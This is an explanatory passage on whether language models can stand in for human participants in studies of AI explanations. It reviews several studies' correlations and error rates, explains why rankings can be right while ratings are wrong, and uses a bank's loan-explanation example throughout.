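Some researchers now use language models in place of participants, which is fast and cheap and can be repeated thousands of times. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, were the first to repeat a user study of explanations in this way. In the original study, people saw an app's verdicts on whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving, or whether a chemical was safe. They rated the explanations, predicted further verdicts and said how confident they were. Seven language models reproduced most of the conclusions, though not equally well.

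Bombassei De Bona and colleagues distinguish general alignment, where the model's ratings favor the same explanation as people's ratings do, from absolute alignment, where the ratings themselves are also similar. A bank choosing between two charts needs only general alignment, but it needs absolute alignment to find out whether applicants understand a chart well enough to appeal.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) ran the largest test of general alignment so far in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*. They had 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus, take part in adapted versions of five earlier studies, and measured agreement with a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order as in the human study and −1 means the reverse.

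| Task | Result with people | Average for 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to watch a recommended film | An order of six types of explanation | 0.76 |
| Learning to judge blood alcohol | Counterfactuals best, then causes, then no explanation | 0.71 |
| Classifying people with an AI's advice | Similar examples best, then no AI, then highlighted features | 0.67 |
| Improving a medical model | Combined display best, then data, then model | 0.57 |
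| Judging plans to get a loan | Less willing to make bigger changes | 0.51 |

These averages are less precise than they look, because three of the studies ranked only three options. Without ties, the correlation in those studies can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and a random order would give a positive one half the time. Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because all 14 models had positive correlations for AI advice and 13 did for blood alcohol. But many of the models learned from similar text, so their results are not independent of each other.

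The loan figure, by contrast, is the correlation between the size of the changes in a plan and how readily the model would make them, with the sign reversed. People showed only a moderate correlation, so a model that scores 0.76 may be more consistent than people are, and therefore a worse imitation of them.

Newer models were not always better stand-ins for people either. In the medical task, Claude 4.5 Sonnet put the three displays in the same order as people did, while the later Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus both scored −0.5. In a text version of the AI advice study, the models were poor substitutes for lay users because they did so well without help that explanations could improve little.

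Kenny and colleagues explain why a model can get the order right and the ratings wrong. Two faulty thermometers can still show which of two rooms is warmer, as long as their errors differ by less than the temperatures do. In the same way, a model is sure to rank explanations i and j correctly if:

|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|

Here μ is people's average rating of an explanation, and ε is the model's error for it. Suppose applicants would rate the bank's chart 3.0 and its counterfactual 3.4. If the model rates them 4.0 and 4.2, its errors are 1.0 and 0.8. These differ by less than 0.4, the gap between the applicants' ratings, so the model gets the order right. If it rates the counterfactual 3.9 instead, the errors differ by 0.5 and it gets the order wrong. The method is therefore safest when people would rate two explanations very differently, which is also when a small pilot study would be enough.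 The bank can't check whether the errors are close enough without asking people.

Running the model more often does not help with this. Kenny and colleagues found that 100 runs were usually enough to get a stable order, but this only means that the same model would give that order again. The detection formula also does not apply to simulated interviews, because a thousand runs of one model are not equivalent to interviews with a thousand independent applicants. A misreading that the model cannot produce will not appear in any of the runs.

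A study of absolute alignment, Wang and Hu's *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026), was much less encouraging. It used language models to repeat an experiment in which people saw the start of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The answers covered five subjects, and the AI sounded confident, moderately sure or unsure. When it sounded unsure, people relied on it 6% to 15% of the time, depending on the subject, while the model Phi-3.5 did so 66% to 93% of the time. The smallest model tested never relied on any answer.

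The best model was off by an average of 22.5 percentage points, compared with 27.2 for using people's overall average for every condition. Another model, Qwen 72B, ranked the conditions much as people did (a correlation of 0.87) but missed the actual rates by 30.9 points. The experiment tested how certain an AI sounds rather than explanations themselves. Wang and Hu also used older open models, so current ones may do better, but they would need to be much more accurate before a bank could use them to estimate how many applicants will follow bad advice.

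Simulation also doesn't solve the problem of missing groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares simulated survey respondents with real ones, and Wang and Hu cite it as evidence that simulation exaggerates the differences between demographic groups. If the bank asked a model to answer as a 75-year-old applicant, the answers might exaggerate how older applicants differ from younger ones.

Researchers who use simulated participants mostly present them as a preliminary step. *ConSim* (2025), which used them to compare explanations on a large scale, describes the results as an approximation that could justify investing in human studies. Kenny and colleagues likewise expect simulation to complement user testing, not replace it. The bank could try out its test questions on a model before paying anyone to answer them.

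Even a perfect imitation of participants would have the same limits as the original study. In the loan study, the closest of the five to Anna's case, participants imagined being refused a loan and rated how willing they would be to follow each plan, but none of them had to find another 300 a month.
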